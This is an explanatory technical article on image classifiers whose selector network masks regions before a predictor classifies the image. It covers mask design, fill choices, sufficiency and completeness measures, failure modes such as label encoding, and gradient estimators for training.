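# Image classifiers that select regions before predicting: how a selector and a predictor are trained together, and how this fails

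## What a region-selecting classifier is and what it promises

A region-selecting image classifier consists of two neural networks, a selector and a predictor. The selector hides most of an image, and the predictor assigns the image to a class using only the part left visible. That part also serves as the explanation, since the predictor received no other pixels. Researchers propose such models mainly for fields like medical imaging, where a doctor wants to check what a diagnosis is based on.

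A region-selecting classifier has two networks, a selector and a predictor. Suppose it has to tell ducks from geese and is given a photograph of a duck on a pond, 224 pixels on each side. The selector receives the whole photograph and outputs a mask of 49 numbers, one for each square of a grid. The mask is 1 for the nine squares that cover the head, bill and neck, and 0 for the other forty. The program paints those forty squares grey and passes the result to the predictor, which outputs 0.9 for duck and 0.1 for goose. Nobody marked the head for the selector. Training adjusts both networks to reduce the predictor's errors on the class labels, and a penalty on the size of the mask stops the selector from keeping every square.

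In symbols, let x be the image and y its label. The selector s computes a mask m = s(x), and a fill q (the grey, in this example) replaces whatever the mask hides. The predictor f then works on the masked image z:

z = m ⊙ x + (1 − m) ⊙ q, and the prediction is f(z).

The sign ⊙ means multiplication position by position. A binary mask contains only 0s and 1s, while a soft mask also allows values in between. Swapping m and 1 − m gives the complement z′ = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ q, which shows only what the mask hid. *Comprehensive Attribution* (Zhang, Lee and Wang, 2024) uses this setup, with the dataset's average pixel value as the fill. The selected content, here the duck's head, is called the rationale. Researchers working on text often call the selector a generator.

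### Explaining a finished model, or building one that selects

Most methods for explaining image classifiers are post-hoc. They take a classifier already trained on whole images and score how much each pixel contributed to one prediction. Some compute the scores from activations inside the network, and some from the gradient of the class score with respect to the pixels. Others cover parts of the image and record how the class score changes. Because the classifier could use the whole image, the resulting heat map is an estimate of which parts mattered.

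The estimate can look right and still be badly wrong. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast MRI, summarises earlier evidence that some heat maps are insensitive to the model's parameters or to the labels. It also describes a benchmark that removed high-scoring pixels and retrained the model, in which several methods did about as well as a random ranking, though the results of such tests depend on what replaces the removed pixels. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that a family of methods, including the widely used SHAP and Integrated Gradients, can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a model behaves. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives a more basic reason for distrust, which is that an explanation that matched the model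 everywhere would be the model, so nobody would need the original.

A region-selecting classifier does not need the estimate. Its mask is a step in the computation, and the predictor receives exactly what the user sees, provided the mask really hides what it covers. For this reason, Vandenhirtz and Vogt (2025) class such models as inherently interpretable in *From Pixels to Perception*. However, this approach requires training a new model, and the masks explain only that model. If a hospital's existing classifier misreads a scan, a selector trained alongside a different predictor cannot be used to explain the error.

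### The certification of exclusion

*Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* (2021), a paper on text models, calls the main benefit "certification of exclusion", meaning that an unselected part of the input cannot have contributed to the prediction. This is true of the predictor but not quite true of the whole model.

If the selector outputs the same binary mask for two photographs, and they agree in every selected square, their masked images are identical. The predictor's outputs are then identical too, whatever the hidden squares contain. If we replace the pond with a car park and the mask doesn't change, the model still outputs 0.9 for duck. But the mask can change, because the selector also takes the hidden squares as input. Leaving out the fill, the whole model computes f(s(x) ⊙ x), where x is both the selector's input and the image being masked. A change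 in a hidden square can move the mask, which reveals other squares to the predictor and changes its output. Hidden pixels can therefore still affect the prediction, but only through the selector.

A mask blocks even the direct route from the hidden pixels to the predictor only if it is binary and the fill does not depend on those pixels. A pixel multiplied by 0.1 looks black to a person, but a network can scale it up again, which is why Vandenhirtz and Vogt insist on binary masks. In *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability*, Formby, Wang and Smith (2026) present their masks as causal explanations of what sufficed for a prediction, but the masks have soft edges, and the hidden area is filled with noise matched to the mean and spread of the whole image. Some information about the hidden pixels therefore gets through, and the strict guarantee does not apply.

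*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) describes several practical uses for the guarantee in text, where it does apply. A developer can separate errors where the model selected the wrong part of the input from errors where it misread the right part, which need different fixes. Someone disputing a decision can point to evidence that the model left out. A user who does not know the right answer can trust the model less when the selection looks irrelevant.

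### What it leaves open

The mask does not show why the selector chose those squares. The selector is an ordinary deep network with access to the whole image, and is as opaque as any other. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a "dominant selector", which bases its choice on one part of the input but passes on a different part that leads the predictor to the same class. In the duck photograph, the selector could recognise the bird from its body and pass on the bill. The user would see a sensible bill and never learn that the selector had used the body. The developer would then sort errors wrongly, because the sorting assumes that the selector only gathers evidence and leaves the decision to the predictor.

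Zheng, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models*, tested how predictable selectors are, using sentences from film reviews. They replaced single words with near-synonyms, kept the cases where the model's prediction stayed the same, and checked whether the selected words had changed. The selection changed in 33.5% of these cases for one model and 22.6% for another. In the less stable model, more than 70% of the changes were to words other than the replaced one. Graduate students with machine-learning knowledge then studied ten of the model's decisions and tried to match selections to the original and altered sentences. They got 45 of 80 right, where guessing would give about 40. The user study is small, and Zheng and colleagues did not test images. A similar test for images would slightly alter a patch of background and check whether the mask moves.

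The mask also doesn't show how the predictor uses the pixels it receives. Rudin makes this point about heat maps, with a photograph of a husky for which the map supporting "Siberian husky" looks essentially the same as the map supporting "transverse flute". The maps show which part of the image the network uses, but not how it uses that part. Likewise, if a selector's mask keeps nine squares showing a duck's head, the predictor could be responding to the shape of the bill, its colour, or a camera artefact in those squares.

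Zheng and colleagues ask what is interpretable about a model whose selector and predictor are both black boxes. For binary masks, I think the answer is that we can see which pixels the predictor had access to. This is limited information, but post-hoc methods cannot provide it.

### From text to images

The design comes from work on text. In *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016) trained one network to select a few words from a beer review and a second to predict the reviewer's ratings from those words alone. The selection was meant to be short and coherent, and to give nearly the same prediction as the full text. The training data contained ratings but did not mark which words supported them. On a test set of about a thousand reviews with annotated sentences, 96% of the words selected to predict the appearance rating came from sentences about appearance, compared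 with 81% for an attention model and 38% for a simple linear classifier.

A second line of work arrived at the same architecture from statistics, through instance-wise feature selection, which picks a new set of variables for each example instead of one set for the whole dataset. *Learning to Explain* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2018) introduced the idea with a method called L2X. L2X has a selector and a predictor, but its purpose is to explain existing models post hoc, so exclusion holds for its own predictor rather than for the classifier under study. In an early image test on handwritten 3s and 8s, L2X chose 4 patches out of 49, and the original classifier, given only those four, made the same prediction as it did on the full image 95.8% of the time. L2X requires the number of selected features to be set in advance. A year later, *INVASE* (Yoon, Jordon and Schaar) let the number vary from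 one example to the next and added a third "baseline" network to help train the selector.

Computer vision had its own version, called hard attention, in which a controller picks a series of small glimpses of the image and the classifier uses only those. By 2014 it worked on digits and other simple images, but it scaled poorly to photographs. *Saccader* (Elsayed, Kornblith and Le, 2019) narrowed the gap. It reached 75% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, using less than a third of each image's area.

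*Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) applied instance-wise selection to chest X-rays. Zhang and colleagues, and Vandenhirtz and Vogt, have since applied it to natural photographs. Work on tabular data also continues. *Hide&Seek* (Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps, 2026) keeps the selector and predictor and tests them mostly on tables of numbers, with handwritten digits as the image example. Much of the theory therefore concerns words or table columns, which are fewer and less redundant than pixels.

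### Measuring what a region tells about the label

We can define a good mask using four quantities from information theory. In the ducks and geese example, we assume the dataset contains equal numbers of each.

The entropy of the label, H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y), measures the uncertainty about the label before anyone looks at the image. With two equally common classes, it is 1 bit.

Conditional entropy, H(Y|Z), is the uncertainty about the class Y that remains after seeing the masked image Z. Suppose Z shows only the head, and the head indicates the right class in 90% of photographs, for ducks and geese alike. Then H(Y|Z) = −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1, or about 0.47 bits.

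Mutual information is the reduction from the one to the other: I(Y;Z) = H(Y) − H(Y|Z), here about 0.53 bits.

Unlike these three, cross-entropy depends on the predictor as well as the photographs. It is the average of −log₂ of the probability that the predictor gives to the true class. A predictor that outputs 0.9 for the class the head indicates scores 0.47 bits, which is the best possible. An overconfident one that outputs 0.99 scores 0.68, and one that always outputs 0.5 scores 1. The excess over the conditional entropy, 0.21 bits for the overconfident predictor, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the true and predicted probabilities. A low cross-entropy on fresh masked images therefore shows that those images carry information about the label, but a high one can mean that the region is uninformative or that the predictor never learned to use it.

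Zhang and colleagues use conditional entropy to define two requirements for a mask:

- Sufficiency: H(Y|Z) = H(Y|X). The selected part predicts the label as well as the whole image X does.
- Completeness: H(Y|Z′) = H(Y). The hidden part carries no information about the label.

Work on text calls the second requirement comprehensiveness, as in *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization* (2025).

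A mask can meet one requirement and fail the other. Suppose the rest of the photograph adds nothing once the head is known. Then H(Y|X) is also 0.47 bits, and the head is sufficient. But plumage is correlated with the head, so suppose the hidden squares alone give the right class 80% of the time. Then H(Y|Z′) is about 0.72 bits instead of 1, and the mask is incomplete by 0.28 bits. Training a selector only for accurate prediction from a small mask does not reward adding the plumage, which would enlarge the mask without improving the prediction. Keeping the entire image satisfies both equations but explains nothing, so every such model needs some limit on the size of the mask.

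Both definitions are affected by the shape of the mask. A masked image shows the mask's outline as well as the selected content, so H(Y|Z) can be low because of where the grey is. The complement also shows the outline, so when a duck is removed, the duck-shaped hole still reveals the label.

### How the promise fails

In interlocking, the selector happens to choose a poor region early in training, and the predictor fits it. That region then gives a lower loss than a better one would, so the selector keeps choosing it. In encoding, the choice of which pixels to show reveals the label. Jethani and colleagues restricted L2X to a single pixel per handwritten digit, and it still classified 96% of the digits correctly. Interlocking and encoding are both called degenerate selection, because the selected content does not support the label. An incomplete mask shows enough to name the class but omits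 other relevant regions, such as a second tumour in a scan. Some masks hide less than they seem to, because a network can still make out the whole picture from dimmed pixels or an even scatter of visible ones. Even a sufficient mask with nothing encoded in it can rely on a background shortcut, such as selecting the pond because ducks in the training photographs were usually on one.

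## Choosing what the mask can hide

A mask can cover four fifths of a photograph and still hide almost no information from the predictor. How much it hides depends on four decisions made before training: which units the selector switches on or off, what values the mask can take, what fills the hidden area, and where in the predictor the mask is applied.

### Pixels, patches or superpixels

The simplest design has one mask value per pixel and trains the selector to keep the fewest pixels that leave the prediction unchanged. Vandenhirtz and Vogt tested this goal with a mask that ignores the image, keeping pixels at regular intervals and removing the rest. They compared a classifier given only these pixels with one given whole images.

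| Dataset | Pixels kept | Accuracy, whole image | Accuracy, evenly spaced pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 20% | 95.79% | 94.56% |
| ImageNet-9 (9 broad classes) | 30% | 94.45% | 93.89% |
| COCO-10 (10 classes) | 40% | 89.36% | 86.79% |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 50% | 71.22% | 70.66% |

The CIFAR-10 result is less surprising given that Vandenhirtz and Vogt enlarged the images from 32 pixels wide to 224, which turned each original pixel into a block of about 49. Keeping a fifth of the pixels leaves around ten per block on average. The ImageNet-9 photographs contain real detail at 224 pixels, but the 30% of pixels that remain would still fill a thumbnail 123 pixels wide, which is enough to recognise most objects.

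Selecting the fewest pixels is therefore a poor goal. The evenly spaced mask is small and nearly sufficient, so rewarding a selector for those two properties does little to favor the duck's head over a scatter of dots. The mask is also far from complete, because the hidden pixels form a picture just as good as the visible one. Selectors do learn such masks in practice. Vandenhirtz and Vogt trained InfoMask, an earlier method that learns a mask pixel by pixel, on ImageNet-9. It reached 94.69% accuracy, but only 38.55% of its selected pixels lay on the annotated object, almost the same as the 38.52% that random selection would give.

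Smaller sets of pixels can be worse still. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) studied classifiers without selectors. They took CIFAR-10 images and repeatedly masked the pixel whose removal least reduced the network's confidence, until only 5% of the pixels (about 51) were left. A network trained on whole images classified 94.76% of these remnants correctly, compared with 95.17% of the whole images. Given a random 5% of pixels instead, it got 10% right, which is chance. Four people who looked at the remnants of 100 images got 19.2% right. On ImageNet, an average of 9% of the image was enough for 90% confidence, and those pixels were often outside the object, such as on the plate and table behind a pizza.

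Carter and colleagues also trained new networks on the remnants alone, which reached 94.96% accuracy. They conclude that the remnants contain real statistical patterns of the dataset. Another possible explanation is that the positions of the pixels reveal the first network's prediction to any network trained on the remnants, because the procedure chose pixels to preserve that prediction. A second network of the same design, trained on whole images, classified only 25.8% of the first network's remnants correctly. Under either explanation, a person cannot check the smallest sufficient set of pixels by looking at it.

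Larger units make this kind of scatter harder, because a selector that works with square patches has to show or hide each patch whole. But the grid ignores what is in the photograph, and may cut the duck's bill in half. Using patches also doesn't guarantee that the prediction depends on which ones are selected. *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Balasubramanian and Feizi, 2022) cites findings that vision transformers, which process an image as a set of patches, can keep up to 60% accuracy on ImageNet when a random 80% of the input is black.

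Vandenhirtz and Vogt's own model, P2P, uses superpixels instead. The standard SLIC algorithm divides the image into about 100 regions of similar colour, averaging 500 pixels each. Because the regions differ from image to image and the selector network has a fixed output size, the selector computes a score for every pixel, and the program averages the scores within each region. The size penalty counts pixels rather than regions, because otherwise the selector could lower the penalty by choosing larger regions.

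P2P also models which regions belong together. For each pixel the selector outputs three further numbers, an embedding, which the program averages over region j to get a vector E_j. The covariance between the scores of regions j and k is the dot product of their vectors:

Σ_jk = E_j · E_k.

During training, the program draws all the region scores together from a normal distribution with this covariance, converts them to probabilities, and samples a 0 or 1 for each region. Suppose the duck's head has the vector (1, 0, 0), its neck (0.8, 0, 0) and the pond (0, 1, 0). The covariance of head and neck is 0.8, so a draw that raises the head's score tends to raise the neck's too. The pond has a covariance of 0 with each, so its score varies independently of both. Dot products guarantee a valid covariance matrix, because for any weights v the variance of the weighted sum of scores is ‖Σ_j v_j E_j‖²,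 which cannot be negative. A user can also display each vector's three numbers as a colour to see which regions the selector treats as related.

On ImageNet-9, P2P reached 94.42% accuracy, and 69.25% of the pixels it selected were on the object. On COCO-10, 47.01% were on the object, compared with 25.47% for random selection. Replacing SLIC with another superpixel algorithm made little difference. On the full ImageNet, P2P was 2.5 points less accurate than the whole-image classifier, even though it kept about half of each image. Vandenhirtz and Vogt do not report results without the covariance, so its contribution is unclear. The case for superpixels is stronger, but their borders follow the edges of objects, so a mask made from them can trace an object's outline.

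### Binary or soft values

A predictor can undo the dimming of a soft mask. Suppose two neighbouring pixels have brightness 0.8 and 0.6, and the mask value at both is 0.1. With a black fill, they become 0.08 and 0.06. If the weights in the predictor's first layer are ten times larger, the layer computes exactly what it would have computed from 0.8 and 0.6 with the original weights. Even if saved as an 8-bit file, the dimmed image would keep about 26 brightness levels, enough for a recognisable picture.

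Dimming also gets around the usual sparsity penalty, which is the average mask value (the L1 penalty). A mask of 0.1 everywhere has the same penalty as a binary mask that keeps a tenth of the image, but it hides nothing from the network. Formby and colleagues therefore replaced this penalty. They fit a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves on the interval from 0 to 1, to the values in each mask, and penalize the KL divergence between the fitted distribution and a target, Beta(0.2, 0.5), which peaks at 0 and 1. A uniformly dimmed mask has no spread, so its penalty is high. But about half of the target distribution lies between 0.05 and 0.95, so a mask that matched it perfectly would still leave much of the image partly visible.

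Another approach keeps soft values but mixes in noise. In the Hide&Seek model of Ellinson and colleagues, a feature with mask value m becomes m·x + (1 − m)·x̂, where x̂ is drawn at random from the feature's values in the dataset. With m = 0.1, our pixel of 0.8 becomes 0.08 + 0.9x̂, and the predictor cannot undo this because it does not receive x̂. If x̂ has a standard deviation of 0.25, the added noise has a standard deviation of 0.225, while the difference between the two pixels shrinks to 0.02.

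This works well for a table, where each column holds a single number. A photograph has many neighbouring pixels with similar values, and a network can average them. Over a patch of 16 by 16 pixels with independent noise, the noise in the average falls to 0.225/16, or about 0.014. The network can then start to detect a difference of 0.02 in average brightness, and so recover a coarse version of the hidden picture. Hide&Seek was tested mostly on tables, so its tests do not show whether this works for photographs. Averaging also reduces the noise that Formby and colleagues use.

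The effect of soft masks depends on how soft they are. COMET, the soft-masking model from *Comprehensive Attribution*, kept nearly all its accuracy when Vandenhirtz and Vogt inverted its masks. By contrast, *Two-stage Vision Transformers and Hard Masking offer Robust Object Representations* (Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues, 2025) reports that replacing binary masks with soft ones reduced accuracy only slightly. Accuracy fell from 86.1% to 85.7% for a bird classifier on unfamiliar backgrounds, and from 88.6% to 86.3% on the hardest group in a test with cats and dogs. The differences were probably small because these soft masks were designed to come out close to 0 or 1.

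I would use binary masks for any model whose explanations people will rely on, because with a continuous mask a reader can't tell how much of a dark area the predictor can use. Binary masks are harder to train, though. A switch between 0 and 1 has no useful gradient, so the selector needs a workaround to learn from the predictor's errors.

### What replaces the hidden part

A convolutional network needs a complete rectangle of numbers, so even pixels hidden by a binary mask need values. Most designs use a constant. Setting the hidden pixels to zero makes them black if the program works on raw pixels. If the program first subtracts the dataset's average colour, as many do, zero gives that average, usually a dull grey.

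A constant fill is easy to recognise. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, trained a small network to detect which pixels of an image had been replaced by the average colour, and it made almost no errors. A predictor can therefore recover the mask M from the masked image Z. Rong and colleagues work out what follows for the information that Z carries about the class Y:

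I(Y;Z) = I(Y;Z|M) + I(Y;M) − I(Y;M|Z).

The first term on the right is the information about the class that the visible content adds once the mask is known. The second is the information in the mask alone, and the third is what the mask would add once Z is known. When the mask can be recovered from Z, the third term is zero and the predictor can use everything the mask reveals about the class, which can be a lot. Rong and colleagues took masks from a post-hoc heat-map method on CIFAR-10 and trained a classifier on them without any pixels from the photographs. It reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for full images. Those masks were not trained to carry the label, and joint training pushes a selector more strongly toward encoding it.

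Constant fills also produce images unlike any photograph. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, blacked out random patches and found that a standard convolutional network, ResNet-50, began to predict crossword puzzles, mazes and cartons. With a quarter of the image gone, its predictions were largely unrelated to what remained. Filling the patches with the dataset's average colour or with random colours gave similar results. Balasubramanian and Feizi, however, found grey somewhat better than black. ResNet-50's accuracy, averaged over removing from none to all of the patches, was 0.24 with grey and 0.18 with black.

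This second problem is less serious for a region-selecting classifier because its predictor trains on masked images. When Jain and colleagues retrained ResNet-50 with half the patches missing, its predictions became much more stable. The problem remains serious if the predictor is a frozen classifier trained only on whole photographs.

Retraining doesn't remove the information in the outline, however. Balasubramanian and Feizi cut objects out of ImageNet photographs along their edges and filled the holes with black or grey. For comparison, they also broke each mask into four pieces and moved them to opposite corners, which hid the same area but lost the shape. For most classes, accuracy was higher with the broken mask, which leaves parts of the object visible. For some, such as T-shirts, it could be higher with the intact mask, because the shape of the hole was a better clue than a partly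 visible shirt. The fill colour also gave clues, some of them false. With a black fill, the network often mistook a prairie grouse for a black grouse. A network trained on images with grey patches was less affected by the fill, but still relied on shape for classes like sunglasses.

Other fills blend in better, with different drawbacks:

- Blur replaces each hidden pixel with an average of its surroundings, including other hidden pixels. Jain and colleagues found that it disturbed the network less than a constant colour. But they could still roughly tell the class of a completely blurred photograph by eye, so blur breaks the guarantee that hidden content stays hidden.
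- Random draws reveal nothing about the hidden pixels when the mask is binary. Ellinson and colleagues show that the predictor cannot detect the replacement if the draws come from the distribution of the hidden features given the visible ones. That distribution is hard to model, so they draw each feature separately. They argue that a predictor would have to learn how the features vary together before it could spot the fakes. For images this is easy. Rong and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.89 between adjacent pixels in CIFAR-10, and a region of independent draws looks like television static.
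- Interpolation estimates the hidden pixels from the visible ones. Rong and colleagues set each missing pixel to a weighted average of its eight neighbours (1/6 for those sharing an edge, 1/12 for the diagonal ones), solve the equations together, and add a little noise. Their detector then made far more errors. They tested it with randomly scattered pixels, though, and the middle of a large hidden region would be a smooth smear.
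- Inpainting uses a generative model to paint something plausible. If the mask hides a dog's snout, Balasubramanian and Feizi point out, the model may paint the snout back in. The painted snout depends only on visible pixels, so no hidden content has leaked. But the predictor now sees a snout where the mask tells the user there was nothing.

None of these fills is both unnoticeable and uninformative, so it would be better not to need one.

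### Masking the image or its features

Everything so far has assumed early masking, where the mask applies to the image before the predictor processes it. Many models with attention maps use late masking instead. They run the whole image through most of the network and apply the mask to the resulting feature map, a coarse grid in which each cell describes one part of the image. If h is the body of the network, g its final classification layer and m′ the mask shrunk to the size of the grid, the two designs compute, leaving out the fill:

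early: g(h(m ⊙ x)), late: g(m′ ⊙ h(x)).

Late masking takes less computation because the selector and predictor can share one pass through the network, but by then each cell has already mixed in pixels from elsewhere. One 3 by 3 convolution combines a pixel with its immediate neighbours, a second reaches two pixels away, and by the end of a deep network a cell may depend on most of the photograph. In a vision transformer, a single attention layer lets every patch receive information from every other. A late mask that keeps only the cells over the duck can therefore still pass on information about the pond.

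Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2023) measured the difference in *Masking Strategies for Background Bias Removal in Computer Vision Models*. They trained classifiers on photographs of 200 bird species, then tested them on the same birds pasted onto other backgrounds. The masks came from a separate network trained on annotated bird outlines, so the experiment tests the effect of where the mask is applied separately from how well a selector chooses regions. The table gives accuracy on the new backgrounds for a convolutional network (ConvNeXt-B) and a vision transformer (ViT-B). In the frozen versions, they trained only the final layer.

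| Network | No mask | Late mask | Early mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B, frozen | 66.0% | 78.0% | 80.1% |
| ConvNeXt-B, fully trained | 76.2% | 78.4% | 87.0% |
| ViT-B, frozen | 76.6% | 76.6% | 86.9% |
| ViT-B, fully trained | 68.4% | 74.8% | 88.8% |

With the frozen ConvNeXt, late masking does nearly as well as early masking, presumably because its features stay close to the pixels they describe. With full training, the gap grows to almost nine points. The transformer's gap is at least ten points whether it is frozen or fully trained. The fully trained results are the relevant ones here because a region-selecting classifier trains its predictor. Aniraj and colleagues also tested a smaller ConvNeXt, moving the mask one stage earlier at a time. Accuracy rose from 77.2% with the mask after the last stage to 81.2% one stage earlier and 88.0% with the mask on the image itself.

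A vision transformer allows early masking without fill. It cuts the image into patches, typically 16 pixels wide, and converts each one separately into a token, a list of numbers that also encodes the patch's position. Because no token contains information from another patch at this point, the program can delete the tokens of the hidden patches and run the remaining layers on the rest, as Jain and colleagues do. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) gives examples of partly masked images that transformers classify correctly when tokens are deleted, but ResNet-50 misclassifies the filled-in versions.

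Deleting tokens leaves the images in a batch with different numbers of tokens, so an alternative is to keep all the tokens and block the hidden ones with an attention mask. In each attention layer, a token collects information from the others according to weights, which a softmax computes from scores. The program adds −∞ to every score that involves a hidden token. For example, if a token has scores of 2, 1 and 3 for three tokens, the softmax gives them weights of 0.24, 0.09 and 0.67. If the third is hidden, its score becomes −∞, its weight is exactly 0, and the other weights rise to 0.73 and 0.27.

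The attention mask must block attention to hidden tokens in every layer, since a single unmasked layer would let their content into the visible tokens. If the predictor averages its tokens at the end, the average must leave out the hidden ones. If the mask also stops hidden tokens from attending to anything, their scores are all −∞ and the softmax divides zero by zero. Blocking only attention to hidden tokens avoids this error and is just as safe, provided nothing later uses the hidden tokens' outputs.

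Convolutional networks have no tokens to delete, so Balasubramanian and Feizi developed a substitute called layer masking. Before each convolution, it erases the hidden area, then fills the few cells nearest the visible area with averages of neighbouring values to avoid a sharp artificial edge. The mask passes through the network alongside the features and shrinks with them. A ResNet-50 that had never trained on masked images kept more than 70% accuracy on ImageNet when half of the patches were removed at random.

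With early masking, the predictor also cannot reuse the selector's features, because the selector computed them from the whole image. The model therefore has to process the image twice. When Aniraj and colleagues removed the second pass from their two-stage transformer, which turned it into a late-masking model, accuracy on birds with unfamiliar backgrounds fell from 86.1% to 76.0%.

Deleting tokens does not hide the mask itself, because the remaining tokens still encode their positions. A predictor trained on such inputs could learn which positions are missing, although Balasubramanian and Feizi write that deletion would make a transformer completely insensitive to the mask's shape. Superpixel borders also cut through patches, so one token can cover both hidden and visible pixels. Jain and colleagues delete a token if any of its pixels should be hidden. This ensures that the predictor receives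 no hidden pixels, but it then receives slightly less of the image than the mask shows to the user.

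## Training the selector and the predictor together

Once the designer has chosen the form of the mask, the selector still has to learn from the predictor's errors which regions to keep. Jethani and colleagues write out the objective that L2X, INVASE and similar methods share. Training maximises

E_(x,y) E_m [ log f_y(z) − λ R(m) ].

The selector outputs a probability for each region, and the program draws a binary mask m from these probabilities. The predictor gives the true class y the probability f_y(z), so the first term is the negative cross-entropy. R(m) is the sparsity penalty, for example the share of the image that the mask shows, and λ is its weight. The first E is an average over the training images, and the second is an average over the random masks.

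Suppose λ is 0.5 and the mask shows only the duck's head, which takes up 9 of the 49 squares. If the predictor outputs 0.9 for duck, the cross-entropy is −ln 0.9 ≈ 0.11 and the penalty is 0.5 × 9/49 ≈ 0.09, which makes 0.20. Showing the whole photograph might raise the output to 0.95, but the total would be 0.05 + 0.50 = 0.55, so the head alone is better. (Training programs use natural logarithms, so these losses are in nats. One bit is 0.69 nats.)

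Different methods derive this objective from different goals. As Ellinson and colleagues explain, L2X trains the selector to maximise the mutual information between the selected features and the label. INVASE and REAL-X, the method of Jethani and colleagues, train it to minimise the KL divergence between the label's distribution given the whole input and its distribution given the selection. On average this divergence is H(Y|Z) − H(Y|X). The selector can change only the H(Y|Z) term in the divergence and in the mutual information, so both goals amount to lowering H(Y|Z). Because the true distribution is unknown, the predictor's cross-entropy is used in place of H(Y|Z).

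One round of joint training goes as follows:

1. The program takes a batch of images with their labels.
2. The selector computes a probability for every region of each image.
3. The program draws a mask from these probabilities and fills in the hidden regions.
4. The predictor classifies the masked images.
5. The program computes the cross-entropy on the true labels and the sparsity penalty.
6. It adjusts the predictor to reduce the cross-entropy, and the selector to reduce the cross-entropy plus the weighted penalty.

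COMET uses a soft mask, so it draws nothing in step 3. It first trains a third network on whole images, then later uses that network to check the hidden part for recognisable content. In step 6, REAL-X trains the predictor on randomly masked images instead of images masked by the selector. The extra networks make training slower. Zhang and colleagues measured 193 seconds per epoch (one pass through the training data) for COMET and 177 for REAL-X, compared with 67 for the plain classifier.

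### Gradients through a yes-or-no choice

Step 6 is routine for the predictor but difficult for the selector. Suppose the selector gives the duck's head a probability p of 0.5. The program draws a random number u between 0 and 1 and shows the head if u is below p. If u is 0.3, the head is visible, and raising p to 0.51 leaves it visible and the loss unchanged. The gradient of the loss with respect to p is therefore zero, so the selector learns nothing from it.

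The average loss, however, does depend on p, the probability that the head is visible. If the loss is 1.0 with the head visible and 1.4 with it hidden, the average is 1.0p + 1.4(1 − p). Its gradient with respect to p is −0.4, so raising p lowers the average loss. With one region, the program could compute this gradient by trying both options. But 100 regions allow 2^100 masks, or about 10^30, so it has to estimate the gradient from a few randomly sampled masks.

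The score-function estimator does this without sending any gradient through the mask. It multiplies the loss by the gradient of the log-probability of the mask that the program drew:

ĝ = L(m) ∇ log q(m).

For the head, the second factor is 1/p = 2 if the head is visible and −1/(1 − p) = −2 if it is hidden. The estimate is either 1.0 × 2 = 2 or 1.4 × (−2) = −2.8. These average to the correct value, −0.4, but each estimate is off by 2.4 and half of them have the wrong sign.

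Subtracting a baseline from the loss reduces this variance. The average stays the same as long as the baseline does not depend on the mask, because the factors 2 and −2 cancel. INVASE subtracts the loss of its baseline network, which receives the whole input. If that loss is 0.9, the two estimates become 0.2 and −1.0, and the error falls from 2.4 to 0.6. With many regions, more noise remains, because the loss used to update the head's probability also depends on whether the sampled mask shows the neck or the pond.

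Yoon and colleagues train INVASE's selector this way, using an actor-critic method from reinforcement learning. The estimates are unbiased, but training is slow. On a table with 11 columns, Ellinson and colleagues found that training took 79 minutes for INVASE, 76 seconds for REAL-X and 3 seconds for L2X. They attribute INVASE's slowness to reinforcement learning, but INVASE also ran for 10,000 epochs and REAL-X for 500. Per epoch, INVASE took only about three times as long as REAL-X. On handwritten digits, Jethani and colleagues found that INVASE selected much the same pixels for every digit, which they attribute to poor optimisation when there are many features.

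L2X and P2P use a relaxation instead, known as the Gumbel-softmax or the Concrete distribution. It replaces the yes-or-no draw with a smooth approximation. For a single region, the formula is

m̃ = σ( [ln(p/(1 − p)) + ln(u/(1 − u))] / T ),

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and T is a setting called the temperature. With p = 0.7 and u = 0.4, the sum in square brackets is 0.44. At T = 1 this gives m̃ = 0.61, and at T = 0.1 it gives 0.99. The value is above 0.5 with probability exactly p, so rounding it gives a correct binary draw. Without rounding, a small change in p changes m̃, the masked image and the loss, so ordinary backpropagation can compute a gradient.

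This is fast, but the gradient is biased because it is computed on slightly dimmed images. Suppose the predictor recognises the head as well at 61% brightness as at full brightness. The gradient for the head is then zero, although hiding the head completely would raise the loss by 0.4. A lower temperature moves m̃ closer to 0 or 1, which reduces the bias but makes the gradients more erratic. At T = 0.1, the gradient of m̃ with respect to the sum in brackets is 2.5 when the sum is 0, and about 0.0005 when it is 1. Most draws then have almost no effect on the selector, so P2P changes the temperature gradually during training. Some programs use the straight-through method, which rounds m̃ before the image is passed to the predictor but uses the gradient of the unrounded value. The predictor then trains on binary masks, but the selector's gradient is still biased.

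REAL-X uses REBAR, which combines both approaches:

ĝ = [L(m) − L(m̃′)] ∇ log q(m) + ∇L(m̃) − ∇L(m̃′).

Here m̃ is a relaxed mask and m is its rounded version. The program then draws a second relaxed mask, m̃′, from those that round to the same m. Because m̃′ is close to m, its loss is a good baseline. A baseline that depends on the mask would normally bias the estimate, but the last two terms correct for this exactly. REBAR is therefore unbiased, and it is usually much less noisy than the plain score-function estimator. However, it requires running the predictor three times per step, on m, m̃ and m̃′.

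The program can usually compute the gradient of the sparsity penalty directly, because the expected number of selected regions is the sum of their selection probabilities.

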